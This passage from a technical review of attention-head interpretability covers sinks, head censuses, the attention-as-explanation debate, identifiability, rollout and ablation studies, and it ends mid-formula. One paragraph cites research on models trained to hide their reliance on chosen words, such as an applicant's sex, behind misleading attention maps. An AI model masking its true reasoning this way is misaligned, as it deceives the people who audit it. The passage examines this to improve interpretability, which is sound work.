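*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of research on attention sinks, lists interpretability among the things they complicate. If a head puts 60 per cent of its weight on the first token of a 2,048-token text, the other 2,047 tokens receive 0.0002 each on average. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, a heatmap of these weights shows a bright column at the left edge and almost nothing else. Deleting the column and rescaling the rest makes the other patterns visible, but it also makes a head that is doing little appear active.

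Some newer designs reduce sinks by giving heads another way to do nothing, such as the extra learned score in gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash or a gate that can scale a head's output close to zero. Maps from gated models may be easier to look at without the bright column, but they can also be more misleading. An inactive head in these models can have any pattern, not necessarily the large weight on the sink that is a sign of inactivity in an ordinary model.

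### A census of Mistral-7B

Oskin's census of Mistral-7B was a first step towards letting existing models use much longer texts. It covers all 1,024 heads on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels, with 102,400 queries in total. For each query, Oskin assigned the head's attention weight to one of twelve operations, based on the position of the token being read relative to the current one. Oskin counted weight on sinks separately, and defined sinks broadly to include the first 64 positions of a passage, every newline and any token that received more than 5 per cent of the passage's attention.

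The table groups some of the smaller operations together. Its percentages are shares of the weight that remains after removing the sinks.

| Where the weight goes | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2 |
| The previous token | 8.1 |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1 |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4 |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7 |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4 |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3 |
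| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8 |
| The token after an earlier occurrence of the current one (induction) | 3.4 |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5 |

About half of the remaining weight goes to the current token and the 64 before it. Distant function words, such as articles and commas, match none of the twelve operations, and Oskin concludes that they behave much like sinks. If so, about two thirds of all attention in the model goes to tokens that contribute little. Distant content words receive only about 7 per cent of the total, including sinks.

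Hardly any head specialised in a single operation. By Oskin's measure of purity, which is based on the share of a head's weight that goes to its largest operation, 1 head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. In the median head, the largest operation had 23 per cent of the weight outside the sinks. The largest operation was attention to distant content words in 490 heads, to the previous token in 214, to the band from 17 to 64 tokens back in 208 and to the current token in 69. The other 43 heads were divided among six more operations.

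This result depends heavily on how finely one divides the operations. A head that spreads its attention smoothly over the last 30 tokens has a simple pattern, but the census counts it as diffuse because its weight is split among five operations. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure local readers, another 159 mixed two families, and 674 combined local reading with distant content and function words. The census therefore makes it hard to defend a catalogue in which each head has one narrow job, but it does not refute the BERT studies, which used coarser labels.

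A quarter of the heads put at least 90 per cent of their weight on sinks for more than 22.6 per cent of queries, but the median head did so for only 3.8 per cent. A typical head is therefore seldom fully idle. It divides its weight between the sinks and the text in proportions that change from one word to the next.

### The heads that find earlier words

Oskin then examined which kinds of attention help to predict the model's output. Oskin started with a simple forecaster that used only the words of the text, then added a rule that finds the earlier occurrence of the current word to which a chosen group of heads attends and predicts the word that followed it there. Oskin measured how much more often the forecast matched Mistral-7B's top prediction with the rule added. Half of the novels were used to select the heads and the other half to test them, and then the halves were swapped.

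Sixteen heads that attended to distant content improved the agreement by about 1.6 percentage points in both directions. The gain was small, but the rule applied to only 10 to 20 per cent of positions. Choosing the latest occurrence of the word, without using attention, gained 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best of four other methods based on the text alone gained 0.96 points. Of the sixteen heads selected in each half, thirteen were the same, and all thirteen were in layers 15 to 22.

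One of the text-based methods looked for the earlier occurrence whose preceding words best matched the current ones. In about a tenth of the cases where the rule applied, these heads were right and this method was wrong. The occurrence the heads chose in those cases usually had no preceding word in common with the current passage. After "to pay the", for instance, they attended to "to tell the coach", from the same scene about a chariot. Oskin concludes that the heads choose partly by content. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because cases where the heads and the text-based method disagree are bound to have little word overlap.

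Attention was stronger when a longer sequence repeated. A token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word received 1.7 times the usual attention for that distance, or 3.8 times if the word before it matched too. For one head in layer 18, the second match raised the figure from 21 times to 176. A textbook induction head matches only one token, so these heads perform a more elaborate version of the same operation.

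Local attention added almost nothing to the forecasts, with a gain of at most 0.08 points for the current token, the previous token and the band from 9 to 16 tokens back. But a head scores in this test only if the word it attends to, or the word after that, is the next word of the text. A head that copies information about the previous token for a later head to use would score zero, even if the later head relied on it heavily.

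### Syntactic paths

The census sorts attention mainly by distance and repetition, so it would count a syntactic head as a local reader. Sashida and colleagues looked directly for attention that follows grammatical links in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. Earlier work had mostly tested one link at a time. In "He sat on the chair", standard annotation links "sat" to "chair" and "chair" to "on", but does not link "sat" to "on". Sashida and colleagues noticed heads that attended directly from "on" to "sat", so they tested such two-step paths as single units.

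For this construction, the best head in each model matched the two-step path far more often than the single link between verb and noun.

| Model | Verb to noun ("sat"–"chair") | Verb to preposition ("sat"–"on") | Verb to preposition, neighbouring words excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 41% | 71% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 70% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27% | 63% | 56% |

Word order partly explains this. These models read from left to right, and the preposition is usually closer to the verb than the noun is. A head at "on" can attend to the nearby "sat", but not to "chair", which comes later. BERT-large, which reads in both directions, scored highest on the single link between noun and preposition.

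Some of the alignment could still come from word position, since a head that always attends to the previous word would match "on" to "sat" without any sensitivity to grammar. Sashida and colleagues addressed this by excluding neighbouring words, which lowered the scores, but the path still scored higher than the single link. The exclusion does not rule out heads that usually attend two or three words back. The score is also from the best of about a thousand heads, and with so many candidates, some will match a frequent pattern well for reasons unrelated to grammar. For many other relations, the single link scored as well as the path or better.

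### Automatic discovery of patterns

The surveys described so far could find only patterns that had been listed in advance. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated attention maps as images and used a vision model to learn which shapes recur. They studied the 3, 7 and 15 billion parameter versions of StarCoder2, a family of open models for writing code.

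Katzy and colleagues trained a vision model to reconstruct attention maps when given half of each map. Training used 72 million maps of 256 tokens each and took less than 100 hours of processor time. They first had to convert the attention weights to logarithms, because a few very large weights otherwise dominated and corrupted the reconstructions. The trained model turns each map into a list of 512 numbers, and maps with similar lists form a cluster. To build the clusters, they gave StarCoder2 ten kinds of gap to fill in Java code, along with sequences of random tokens for comparison. The smallest StarCoder2 model alone produced 79 million maps.

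Many clusters had familiar shapes, such as diagonal bands resembling those of induction heads and vertical lines marking single tokens that drew attention from across the input. Some maps combined both, which suggests that one head can do several things at once. Katzy and colleagues also found square blocks with bright diagonals, a pattern they had not seen described before. The squares did not appear when the input was random, so the team suggests that they mark heads engaged in meaningful computation. But the squares may simply follow the layout of the text, since Java code has nested blocks and repeated lines that random tokens lack.

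The clusters help predict whether StarCoder2 will fill a gap correctly. Katzy and colleagues trained a classifier to predict this using only the cluster that each head's map belonged to. StarCoder2 was correct on half the samples, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The classifier scored 55 to 60 per cent when the gap was a variable name or a text string, and just over 70 per cent with the largest model when it was the end of a line. A few heads, which differed from task to task, accounted for most of the classifier's success.

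The method failed to cluster similar squares of different sizes together, because the vision model encodes the picture as a whole. Someone also has to look at each cluster and decide what it means. But the method groups millions of maps into few enough clusters for people to inspect, which none of the visualisation tools for single texts can do.

### Do early layers read locally and late layers globally?

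Reviews often state that early layers attend to nearby words and later layers to the whole text. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* makes the claim in two places and cites no measurement in either. It adds that attention is more focused in early layers and more spread out in later ones, as measured by entropy:

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

Entropy is zero when a head puts all its weight on one token, and it grows as the weight spreads. Low entropy doesn't mean that attention is local. A head that attends only to the first token of a long text has an entropy of zero, although it attends as far back as it can, while one that divides its weight equally among the last eight tokens is entirely local but has an entropy of about 2.1. Since 84 per cent of attention in layer 2 of Mistral-7B goes to sinks, low entropy in early layers could easily reflect the sinks. Average distance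 has the same problem, because weight on the first token counts as very distant attention.

With the sinks removed, the census shows hardly any change with depth in Mistral-7B, so the claim as usually stated is wrong for that model. Oskin divided the layers into groups and found that in every group the current token and the 64 before it received between 48 and 57 per cent of the remaining attention weight, while distant content words received 18 or 19 per cent.

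A narrower version of the claim may be right. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reported a fall in attention to the five preceding tokens. This is compatible with the census, whose local share covers the preceding 64 tokens. If later layers moved weight from the nearest five tokens to the rest of that range, the local share would stay the same.

The monograph also places syntactic patterns in the middle layers. But Sashida and colleagues found that in two of their three generative models, GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-8B, the heads that best matched the verb-and-preposition construction tended to cluster in shallower layers.

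Depth affects what attention to distant text achieves more than it affects how common that attention is. In Mistral-7B, every layer has heads whose largest operation is attending to distant content. These heads are only modestly more common in layers 15 to 22 (57 per cent of heads) than elsewhere (45 per cent). Yet all thirteen heads that Oskin selected in both halves of the novels were in those eight layers. A search through all 1,024 heads for the 40 best forecasters gave a somewhat wider range, with 37 in layers 15 to 22 or 25 to 31. When the model retrieved a fact planted far back in a long document, attention to that fact peaked at layer 15.

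All of this comes from one model with 7 billion parameters. In the census, "distant" means at least 65 tokens back, or a few sentences, in a passage of 2,048 tokens. Patterns could well differ in code, dialogue or passages of 100,000 tokens.

### Patterns and their importance

Two of these research groups also intervened on heads they had selected by attention pattern. Their results show that a head's pattern is an unreliable guide to its importance. Sashida and colleagues took the 10 per cent of heads that best matched a relation and made them spread their attention evenly over the preceding text, leaving the weight on the first token unchanged. In GPT-2 XL, this reduced accuracy on a grammar test by 1.4 percentage points for heads matching the verb-noun link and by 4.8 points for heads matching the verb-preposition path. Both reductions were larger than for the same number of random heads.

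So far this supports the syntactic reading. But the same heads mattered much more on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy fell by 4.7 and 25 points, so the path heads evidently contribute to much more than grammar. For one loose kind of link between clauses, disabling the matching heads did no more damage than disabling random ones, even though the matching heads' attention had followed the relation better than that of other heads.

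Katzy and colleagues switched off the heads whose patterns had been most useful to their classifier. Switching off a small number improved the model's answers, which should have become worse if those patterns marked heads that the model needed. For line endings, the largest model gained 271 correct answers in 2,000 attempts. The unaltered model had got half of those attempts wrong, so the gain in normal use would probably be smaller. When hundreds of heads were switched off, the model got nothing right. Katzy and colleagues suspect that several circuits compete to produce the answer and that removing a few heads lets one of them prevail, but they did not test this.

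Oskin did not ablate the thirteen heads in layers 15 to 22, so it is unclear whether they help produce Mistral-7B's output. Their attention predicts what the model will generate, but it could also do so if other components produced the word and these heads merely attended to matching text. Only experiments such as ablation can distinguish between these possibilities. Other researchers have ablated retrieval heads, which Oskin believes are the same kind of head.

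## The argument over attention weights as explanations

Since 2019, researchers have argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. When a model classifies a film review as negative and the attention map highlights "waste", people often conclude that "waste" was the reason. This assumes the map is a faithful explanation, meaning one that identifies what actually produced the output. The first papers in the dispute tested small classifiers that predate large language models, but the underlying mathematics applies to any attention head.

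### The case against

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied classifiers built on a bidirectional LSTM. A bidirectional LSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and gives each word a vector, called its hidden state, that can reflect the whole text. A single attention layer then weights the hidden states, and the model uses their weighted average to classify the text. The tasks included judging film reviews, telling hockey posts from baseball posts, spotting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about news articles.

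Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They used two such measures, the gradient (how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in the word) and the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the attention weights' ranking using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The ranges in the table cover the different classes in a task.

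| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and deletion, LSTM | Attention and gradient, no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank about 69 per cent of word pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50. The correlations are much higher in the last column, which is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM's hidden states cause the mismatch. The state at "waste" also holds information about other words, so weight on that state is not weight on that word alone.

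They then searched, text by text, for very different weights α′ that would leave the prediction almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\alpha'} \; \text{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\alpha'), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. TVD is half the summed absolute difference between two sets of predicted probabilities, and the search allowed a TVD of up to ε, set at 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. It often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", yet the model's score was 0.01 both times. Shuffling that review's weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006. In summaries of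 patients with diabetes, however, moving the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words decide the case.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged several weaknesses in their study. Gradients and deletion are not a ground truth. The many irrelevant words in a text may lower τ even when two measures agree on the few that matter, although gradients and deletion mostly agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. The trained attention layer also might never produce the substitute weights.

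### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing and focused on the search for substitute weights. A trained component computes the attention weights from the hidden states. Jain and Wallace had overwritten its output separately for each text, without showing that any one model would produce the substitute weights across a dataset.

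The search could also alter the attention weights in many ways. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, which the classifier reduces to one score. The weights must sum to 1 and keep that score the same. These two conditions leave 177 independent ways to alter the 179 weights, as long as none becomes negative.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests of their own on the binary classification tasks. They first retrained the LSTM with equal weight on every word to see whether it needed attention. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.71 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on sorting business news from world news. They argued that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it," and so dropped both topic-sorting tasks.

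Next they trained eight models from different random seeds. The attention weights stayed similar across seeds on a set of short film-review sentences. But the weights varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found for these patients less surprising.

The third test replaced the text-by-text search with an adversarial model, trained as a whole to copy the original's predictions while attending differently:

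$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here *a* is the adversary and *b* the original. KL is another measure of how far two sets of weights differ, and λ sets how much that difference counts. On IMDb reviews, one adversary reached an average JSD of 0.62, close to the maximum, and its F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. For diabetes, an adversary with a JSD of 0.65 had an F1 of only 0.69. So a single coherent model can attend very differently and still predict well on some tasks, which supports a good part of Jain and Wallace's point. For a given change in the predictions, though, the whole-model adversaries' attention weights diverged less from the original's than the text-by-text search had suggested they could.

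Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested the weights in a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. On IMDb reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.888 with its own learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversary's weights. Ordinary attention weights therefore carry information about which words matter for the task.

The adversary's weights may still correctly show which hidden state the adversary used. Its LSTM may have stored the evidence from "waste" in the hidden state at "was", and its attention layer may have read it there. In that case, the weights would be accurate for the adversary but useless to a classifier that sees only the word "was".

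Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, raised two further doubts about the adversarial training. An adversary that has to repeat the original model's predictions, mistakes included, will tend to exploit the same patterns in the data and so attend to similar words. A reader also can't tell from a high JSD whether the new weights fall on irrelevant words or on equally good evidence. They report that Serrano and Smith (2019) ran a range of tests on whether attention weights match a word's impact on the prediction, and concluded that the weights are not a fail-safe indicator of importance.

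### Plausible and faithful explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. A plausible explanation convinces people, whether or not it describes what the model did. Several plausible explanations can exist for one prediction, so finding alternative weights does not refute the original ones. The right test of plausibility would be to ask people, which neither pair of researchers did. Alternative weights are a bigger problem for someone who wants a faithful explanation, which must describe what the model did. If a model can reach the same prediction with very different weights, the weights alone do not explain how it got from input to output.

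Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse. Tutek and Šnajder say that a faithful measure represents the true reasoning behind a decision, but they then define faithful weights as those that fall on words a human reader would judge relevant, which is a definition of plausibility. If a classifier had learned to detect diabetes from the name of a hospital ward, a faithful explanation would highlight that name, even though a human reader would judge it irrelevant.

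The opposite case, in which a model relies on words that receive little attention, is more dangerous. Tutek and Šnajder cite work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little attention on chosen words without losing accuracy. A model trained this way to screen job applications could rely on an applicant's sex while its attention map highlighted only qualifications.

### From recurrent classifiers to large transformers

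Some of these findings depend on the recurrent design. An LSTM combines the words of a text before the attention layer acts, which is why equal weights could work nearly as well as learned ones. A standard transformer needs attention because only its heads move information between positions, but it may not need every head.

Transformers also mix information from different words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that in BERT a word usually remains the largest single contributor to the vector at its own position, but its share falls in deeper layers as context mixes in.

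The type of attention may matter too. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, estimated how much information each hidden state in small classifiers shared with the output. Additive attention, used in most of the experiments described so far, was more reliable than the scaled dot-product attention of transformers at giving higher weights to more informative states. But Jain and Wallace found the two types broadly comparable in their own tests, so this result is only a hint that the type matters.

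None of these results says how a large language model would respond if someone moved its attention elsewhere, which a 2026 test tried directly.

### Different weights, same output

Suppose a name occurs twice in a text and a head has the same value, (2, 0), at both occurrences. If their weights are 0.5 and 0.2, together they contribute 0.7 × (2, 0), or (1.4, 0). Swapping the weights, or setting both to 0.35, gives the same result. The map shows much more weight on the first occurrence, but that difference has no effect on anything the model does next.

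In a long text, different attention weights can give the same output even when the tokens' values differ. Suppose each value vector in a head has a single entry, and three tokens have values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The attention map highlights the middle token in the first case and the other two in the second.

Brunner and colleagues proved the general result. Let *a* be the row of weights for one query, and let *T* be the matrix whose rows are the vectors the head would take from each token at full weight. The head's output is *aT*, and a change *ã* in the weights leaves it alone whenever

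$$\tilde a\, T = 0, \qquad \sum_j \tilde a_j = 0, \qquad a_j + \tilde a_j \ge 0 .$$

If a value has *d* entries, the first condition gives at most *d* equations, and the second adds one more. With *n* tokens, that leaves at least *n* − *d* − 1 independent directions in which the weights can change. Mistral-7B's values have 128 entries, so a head reading 8,192 tokens has at least 8,063 such directions. The third condition does not remove any of them, because softmax weights are always above zero and a small enough step in any direction keeps them positive. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output, and nobody can recover the actual weights from the output alone. Brunner and colleagues call such weights non-identifiable.

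The theorem guarantees that alternative weights exist, but not that they would look any different on a heatmap. Weights cannot be negative, and in most long texts many are close to zero, so the weights can move only a tiny distance in some directions. If one token has nearly all the weight, they may have almost no room to move at all.

The proof also treats the weights as free numbers, whereas a head has to compute them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) accounts for this and finds that identifiability depends heavily on the length of the key vectors. A rough count of degrees of freedom may explain this result. With the keys fixed, only a different query can change the weights, so the weights have at most as many degrees of freedom as the query has entries. Keeping the output the same imposes about as many constraints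 as the value vector has entries. Queries and values usually have the same length, so in general these constraints leave no continuous range of alternative weights.

The model did compute one particular set of weights, but the theorem undermines the inference that a difference in weight means a difference in effect.

### Models that solve a task with unreadable attention

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* whether a model's attention has to reflect the structure of the task it solves. They used bracket languages, in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model must identify the most recent unclosed bracket. One would expect a readable head to attend to that bracket.

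Wen and colleagues proved that it need not. Their theorem concerns transformers with two layers and makes several assumptions:

- The first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and nesting depth.
- A normalisation step rescales the second layer's attention output to a fixed length, and no bracket's value vanishes in that step.
- The model minimises squared error on bracket strings of every length.

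Under these assumptions, every matching pair of brackets has to satisfy a balance condition. In the notation used earlier for queries and keys,

$$(e - e')\, W_Q W_K^{\top} (e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}})^{\top} = 0$$

for any two closing brackets *e* and *e′* that supply the query. The gap in score between an open bracket and its partner must therefore be the same whichever closing bracket is attending. Because of the softmax, the ratio of their weights is then constant too.

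This lets matched brackets cancel. Suppose an open bracket always gets twice the weight of its partner, and their values are (1, 0) and (−2, 0). Their contributions then add up to zero at every later position. After "[()", only the first bracket is left in the sum, and the feed-forward block can compute that "]" may come next. If a pair did not cancel, enough copies of it would leave a combined remainder that outweighed the unmatched bracket, and the model would fail on long strings.

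The condition barely constrains which brackets get the most weight. Equal weights satisfy it, for instance with values of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer model with uniform attention can handle bracket strings of any length, given a starting token and a large enough feed-forward block. The models they trained with uniform attention were more than 99 per cent accurate, even though the attention maps of such models contain no information about the task.

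Wen and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer models with one head per layer, because a proof that such solutions exist does not show that training finds them. All of the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most did not attend to the last unmatched bracket. Across 40 random starts, the attention maps for one bracket string differed by 2.20 on average (the sum of squared differences between cells), while purely random maps differed by 2.85. When they fixed the first layer to meet the theorem's assumption, the average difference fell to 0.24 in one of the versions they tried, so those models varied far less than the theorem permits.

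Readable patterns were also unreliable. In a four-layer model that had learned to copy its input, one layer attended to closing brackets. This pattern was irrelevant to the task, because the residual stream already holds the bracket and copying it requires nothing from any other position.

These models are tiny and process an artificial language. Larger models have more possible solutions, so they have unreadable ones too, but the theorem does not establish how often training on ordinary text produces them. Wen and colleagues accept that readable patterns can emerge. They also say their results do not conflict with research that traces whole circuits in a particular model, because they are criticising the practice of judging a model from one component at a time.

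### Attempts to repair the weights

Researchers have proposed several corrections to raw attention weights. Each answers some of the objections and leaves others standing.

| Correction | Takes account of the values | Gives one answer when several sets of weights produce the same output | Follows words through the layers | Measures the effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective attention | Partly | Yes | No | No |
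| Norm weighting | Size only | No | No | No |
| Rollout and flow | No | No | Roughly | No |
| Gradient weighting | Size and direction | No | No | Approximately |

**Effective attention.** Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that has no influence on the head's output:

$$a^{\perp} = a - \text{Proj}(a),$$

where Proj(*a*) is the projection of *a* onto the directions that *T* turns into zero. Two tokens with equal values always get equal effective weights. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, both sets of weights become 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which still give an output of 1. But these sum to 0.6, and in other cases some are negative, so they are no longer shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, intended to restore identifiability while keeping the weights a probability distribution. Effective attention also makes no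 difference in short texts. BERT's values have 64 entries, and in texts with fewer tokens than that, Brunner and colleagues found effective and raw attention identical.

**Norm weighting.** Kobayashi and colleagues replace each weight with the length of the vector the head actually adds:

$$a_{ij} \;\rightarrow\; \lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x_j) = x_j W_V W_O$$

One correction is to multiply each token's value vector by its attention weight and measure the length of the result (leaving out the constant terms that some models add). This gives less prominence to tokens that have large weights but small values, such as "The" in the three-token example. Kobayashi and colleagues tested it on a transformer trained to translate German into English, using human annotations of which German word corresponds to which English one. In the best layer, picking the German word with the largest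 weight gave an error rate of 29.8 per cent, and picking the one with the longest vector gave 25.0. A dedicated alignment program had an error rate of 21.0. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5 for weights and 60.4 for vector lengths, so the correction helps, but most layers are still a poor guide to which words correspond.

Norm weighting ignores direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both score highly even though they cancel. The vectors for matched brackets cancel in this way in the construction by Wen and colleagues. Even with norm weighting, one occurrence of the repeated name still ranks above the other.

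**Rollout and flow.** Abnar and Zuidema proposed these two methods in 2020 to deal with the mixing of words across layers. Rollout averages the maps of a layer's heads into one map *A*. It then averages *A* with the identity matrix *I*, to represent what the residual stream carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the results for all layers:

$$R = \tilde A_L \cdots \tilde A_2\, \tilde A_1, \qquad \tilde A = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + I)$$

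The table shows invented attention weights for a two-layer model given the text "red car stopped". The values after the arrow are the weights averaged with the identity matrix.

| Attending position | red | car | stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "red" | 1 → 1 | – | – |
| Layer 1, "car" | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.2 → 0.6 | – |
| Layer 1, "stopped" | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.6 → 0.8 |
| Layer 2, "stopped" | 0.1 → 0.05 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.55 |

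To find how much "red" contributes to the final vector at "stopped", we follow every route between them and add up the products:

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.55 \times 0.1 = 0.265$$

The same calculation gives 0.295 for "car" and 0.44 for "stopped". In the second layer's map, "red" has only an eighth of the weight of "car", but rollout gives them almost equal scores because the first layer had already mixed much of "red" into "car".

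Flow treats the adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could pass between "stopped" and each word. The narrowest pipe limits each route, so the total for "red" is 0.05 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.55. For "car" it is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Flow therefore ranks "red" above "car", the reverse of rollout's ranking from the same two maps.

Neither method uses the values, so neither can show whether what the second layer copied from "car" included anything about "red". Both also leave out the feed-forward blocks.

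Attention sinks are another problem for rollout. Suppose that every head in a 32-layer model gives 60 per cent of its weight to the first token, about the share that Oskin measured for all sinks together in Mistral-7B. After the averaging step, each layer passes on 70 per cent of the other tokens' share. By the last layer, they have 0.7³² of the total, or about 0.001 per cent, so rollout attributes almost everything to the first token, even though it contributes very little.

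**Gradient weighting.** This method multiplies each weight by the gradient of the model's score *s* for the predicted word. By the chain rule,

$$a_{ij}\, \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_{ij}} = a_{ij}\; g \cdot f(x_j),$$

where *g* is the gradient of *s* with respect to the head's output. The product counts only the part of a token's contribution that raises or lowers the score, so it reflects both the size and the direction of the value. The gradient alone would not be enough. As Kobayashi and colleagues point out, the gradient of a product *ka* with respect to *a* is *k*, whatever the size of *a*. An analysis that uses only gradients therefore ignores the size of its input, much as raw attention weights ignore the values.

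Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing something. Suppose *s* is the probability of the answer and two heads each supply enough evidence to make the answer nearly certain. Slightly reducing either head's contribution hardly changes *s*, so gradient weighting assigns almost no importance to either head, although the model would no longer produce the answer if both were switched off.

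## Experiments that remove, replace or redirect heads

To test whether a model needs a head, researchers change the head while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. They can switch it off, replace its output with one recorded on a different text, change where it attends, or replace its attention with a rule simple enough to read. The results often contradict the attention map. Researchers can remove some heads with striking patterns without much effect on performance, while some heads with modest weights are essential to a task.

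### What each intervention can show

Ablation amounts to putting a switch $g_h$ on each head in a layer:

$$\text{output} = \sum_h g_h \, \text{head}_h(x)$$

Each head's switch is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the head's output from the residual stream. This is crude because a head may add much the same vector on every text. Later layers always had that vector during training and can malfunction without it, even if it carried no information about the text. Many researchers therefore use mean-ablation, which replaces the output with its average over many texts and so removes only what varies between them.

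If switching off a head makes the answer worse, the model needed that head on that text. But a right-or-wrong test also depends on how close the model already was to a different answer. Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, switched off heads one at a time in the later layers of Aya-23 8B, a multilingual model. Asked which kind of uranium compound is more dangerous, the intact model correctly chose insoluble compounds, but switching off any one of eight heads, spread over seven layers, changed the answer to soluble ones. All eight heads are unlikely to specialise in this distinction. The model was probably close to undecided, so a small disturbance was enough to change its answer. Measuring the scores of the two answers would show how small the disturbance was.

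Patching compares two texts that differ in one respect. Given "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", the model should predict "Mary". A researcher can record a head's output on this sentence and insert it when the model processes a version in which Mary is the giver. If the model now favours "Mary", that output alone is enough to change the answer. Inserting an uninformative output into the original sentence tests whether the correct prediction depends on the head's normal output, and a head can pass either test while failing the other.

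Researchers can also redirect a head by changing its scores before the softmax. In the three-token example, adding 2 to the score of "cat" raises its weight from 0.24 to 0.71. The values and the OV circuit stay as they were, so the experiment tests only whether it matters where the head attends. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, use a method that forces a chosen set of *n* tokens to receive a total weight of *C*, by setting the score of each to

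$$s' = \log\left(\frac{C}{n\,(1-C)} \sum_{k \,\text{not chosen}} e^{s_k}\right).$$

To give "cat" a weight of 0.99, the formula raises its score from 1 to 6.7. Maka and colleagues use this method to separate three claims that people often conflate when they say a head has a function. The first is that the head attends to a relation, such as the one between a pronoun and its noun, which its average weight shows. The second is that the task depends on that attention, so performance falls when *C* is 0.01. The third is that the task benefits from more of it, so performance rises when *C* is 0.99. An attention map is evidence only for the first claim.

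### From pruning to retrieval heads

In 2019, Michel and colleagues removed up to half of the heads in trained transformers with little loss of accuracy, according to Naufil, and Voita and colleagues also found that a model could do without most of its heads. These results reveal little about the heads that remain. Pruning first removes the heads that are least useful for one task, and a head that is useless for translation may matter for something else.

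Research on retrieval heads began in 2024, when Wu and colleagues hid a short passage (the needle) in a long irrelevant text (the haystack), asked the model about it and scored each head on whether it retrieved the answer. A head gains credit when its largest attention weight falls on a token in the needle and the model is generating that same token. Gema, Alex and Minervini object in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) that this rule can find only heads that copy.

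Suppose the needle is "Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower" and the question is who lives in Paris. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" while writing a vector that makes "Yuki" more likely. Wu and colleagues' rule would not count this, because the attended token isn't the answer. In an illustration by Gema and colleagues, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to the score of "Yuki", while another gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that score. Ranking by attention would place the first head above the second, although only the second raises the score of the correct answer.

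Their method, LOCOS, ranks heads by what they write. For each position *j*, it takes the vector that the head copies from there and measures how far that vector raises the score of the correct answer *y*:

$$\phi_j = a_j \,(v_j W_O) \cdot u_y ,$$

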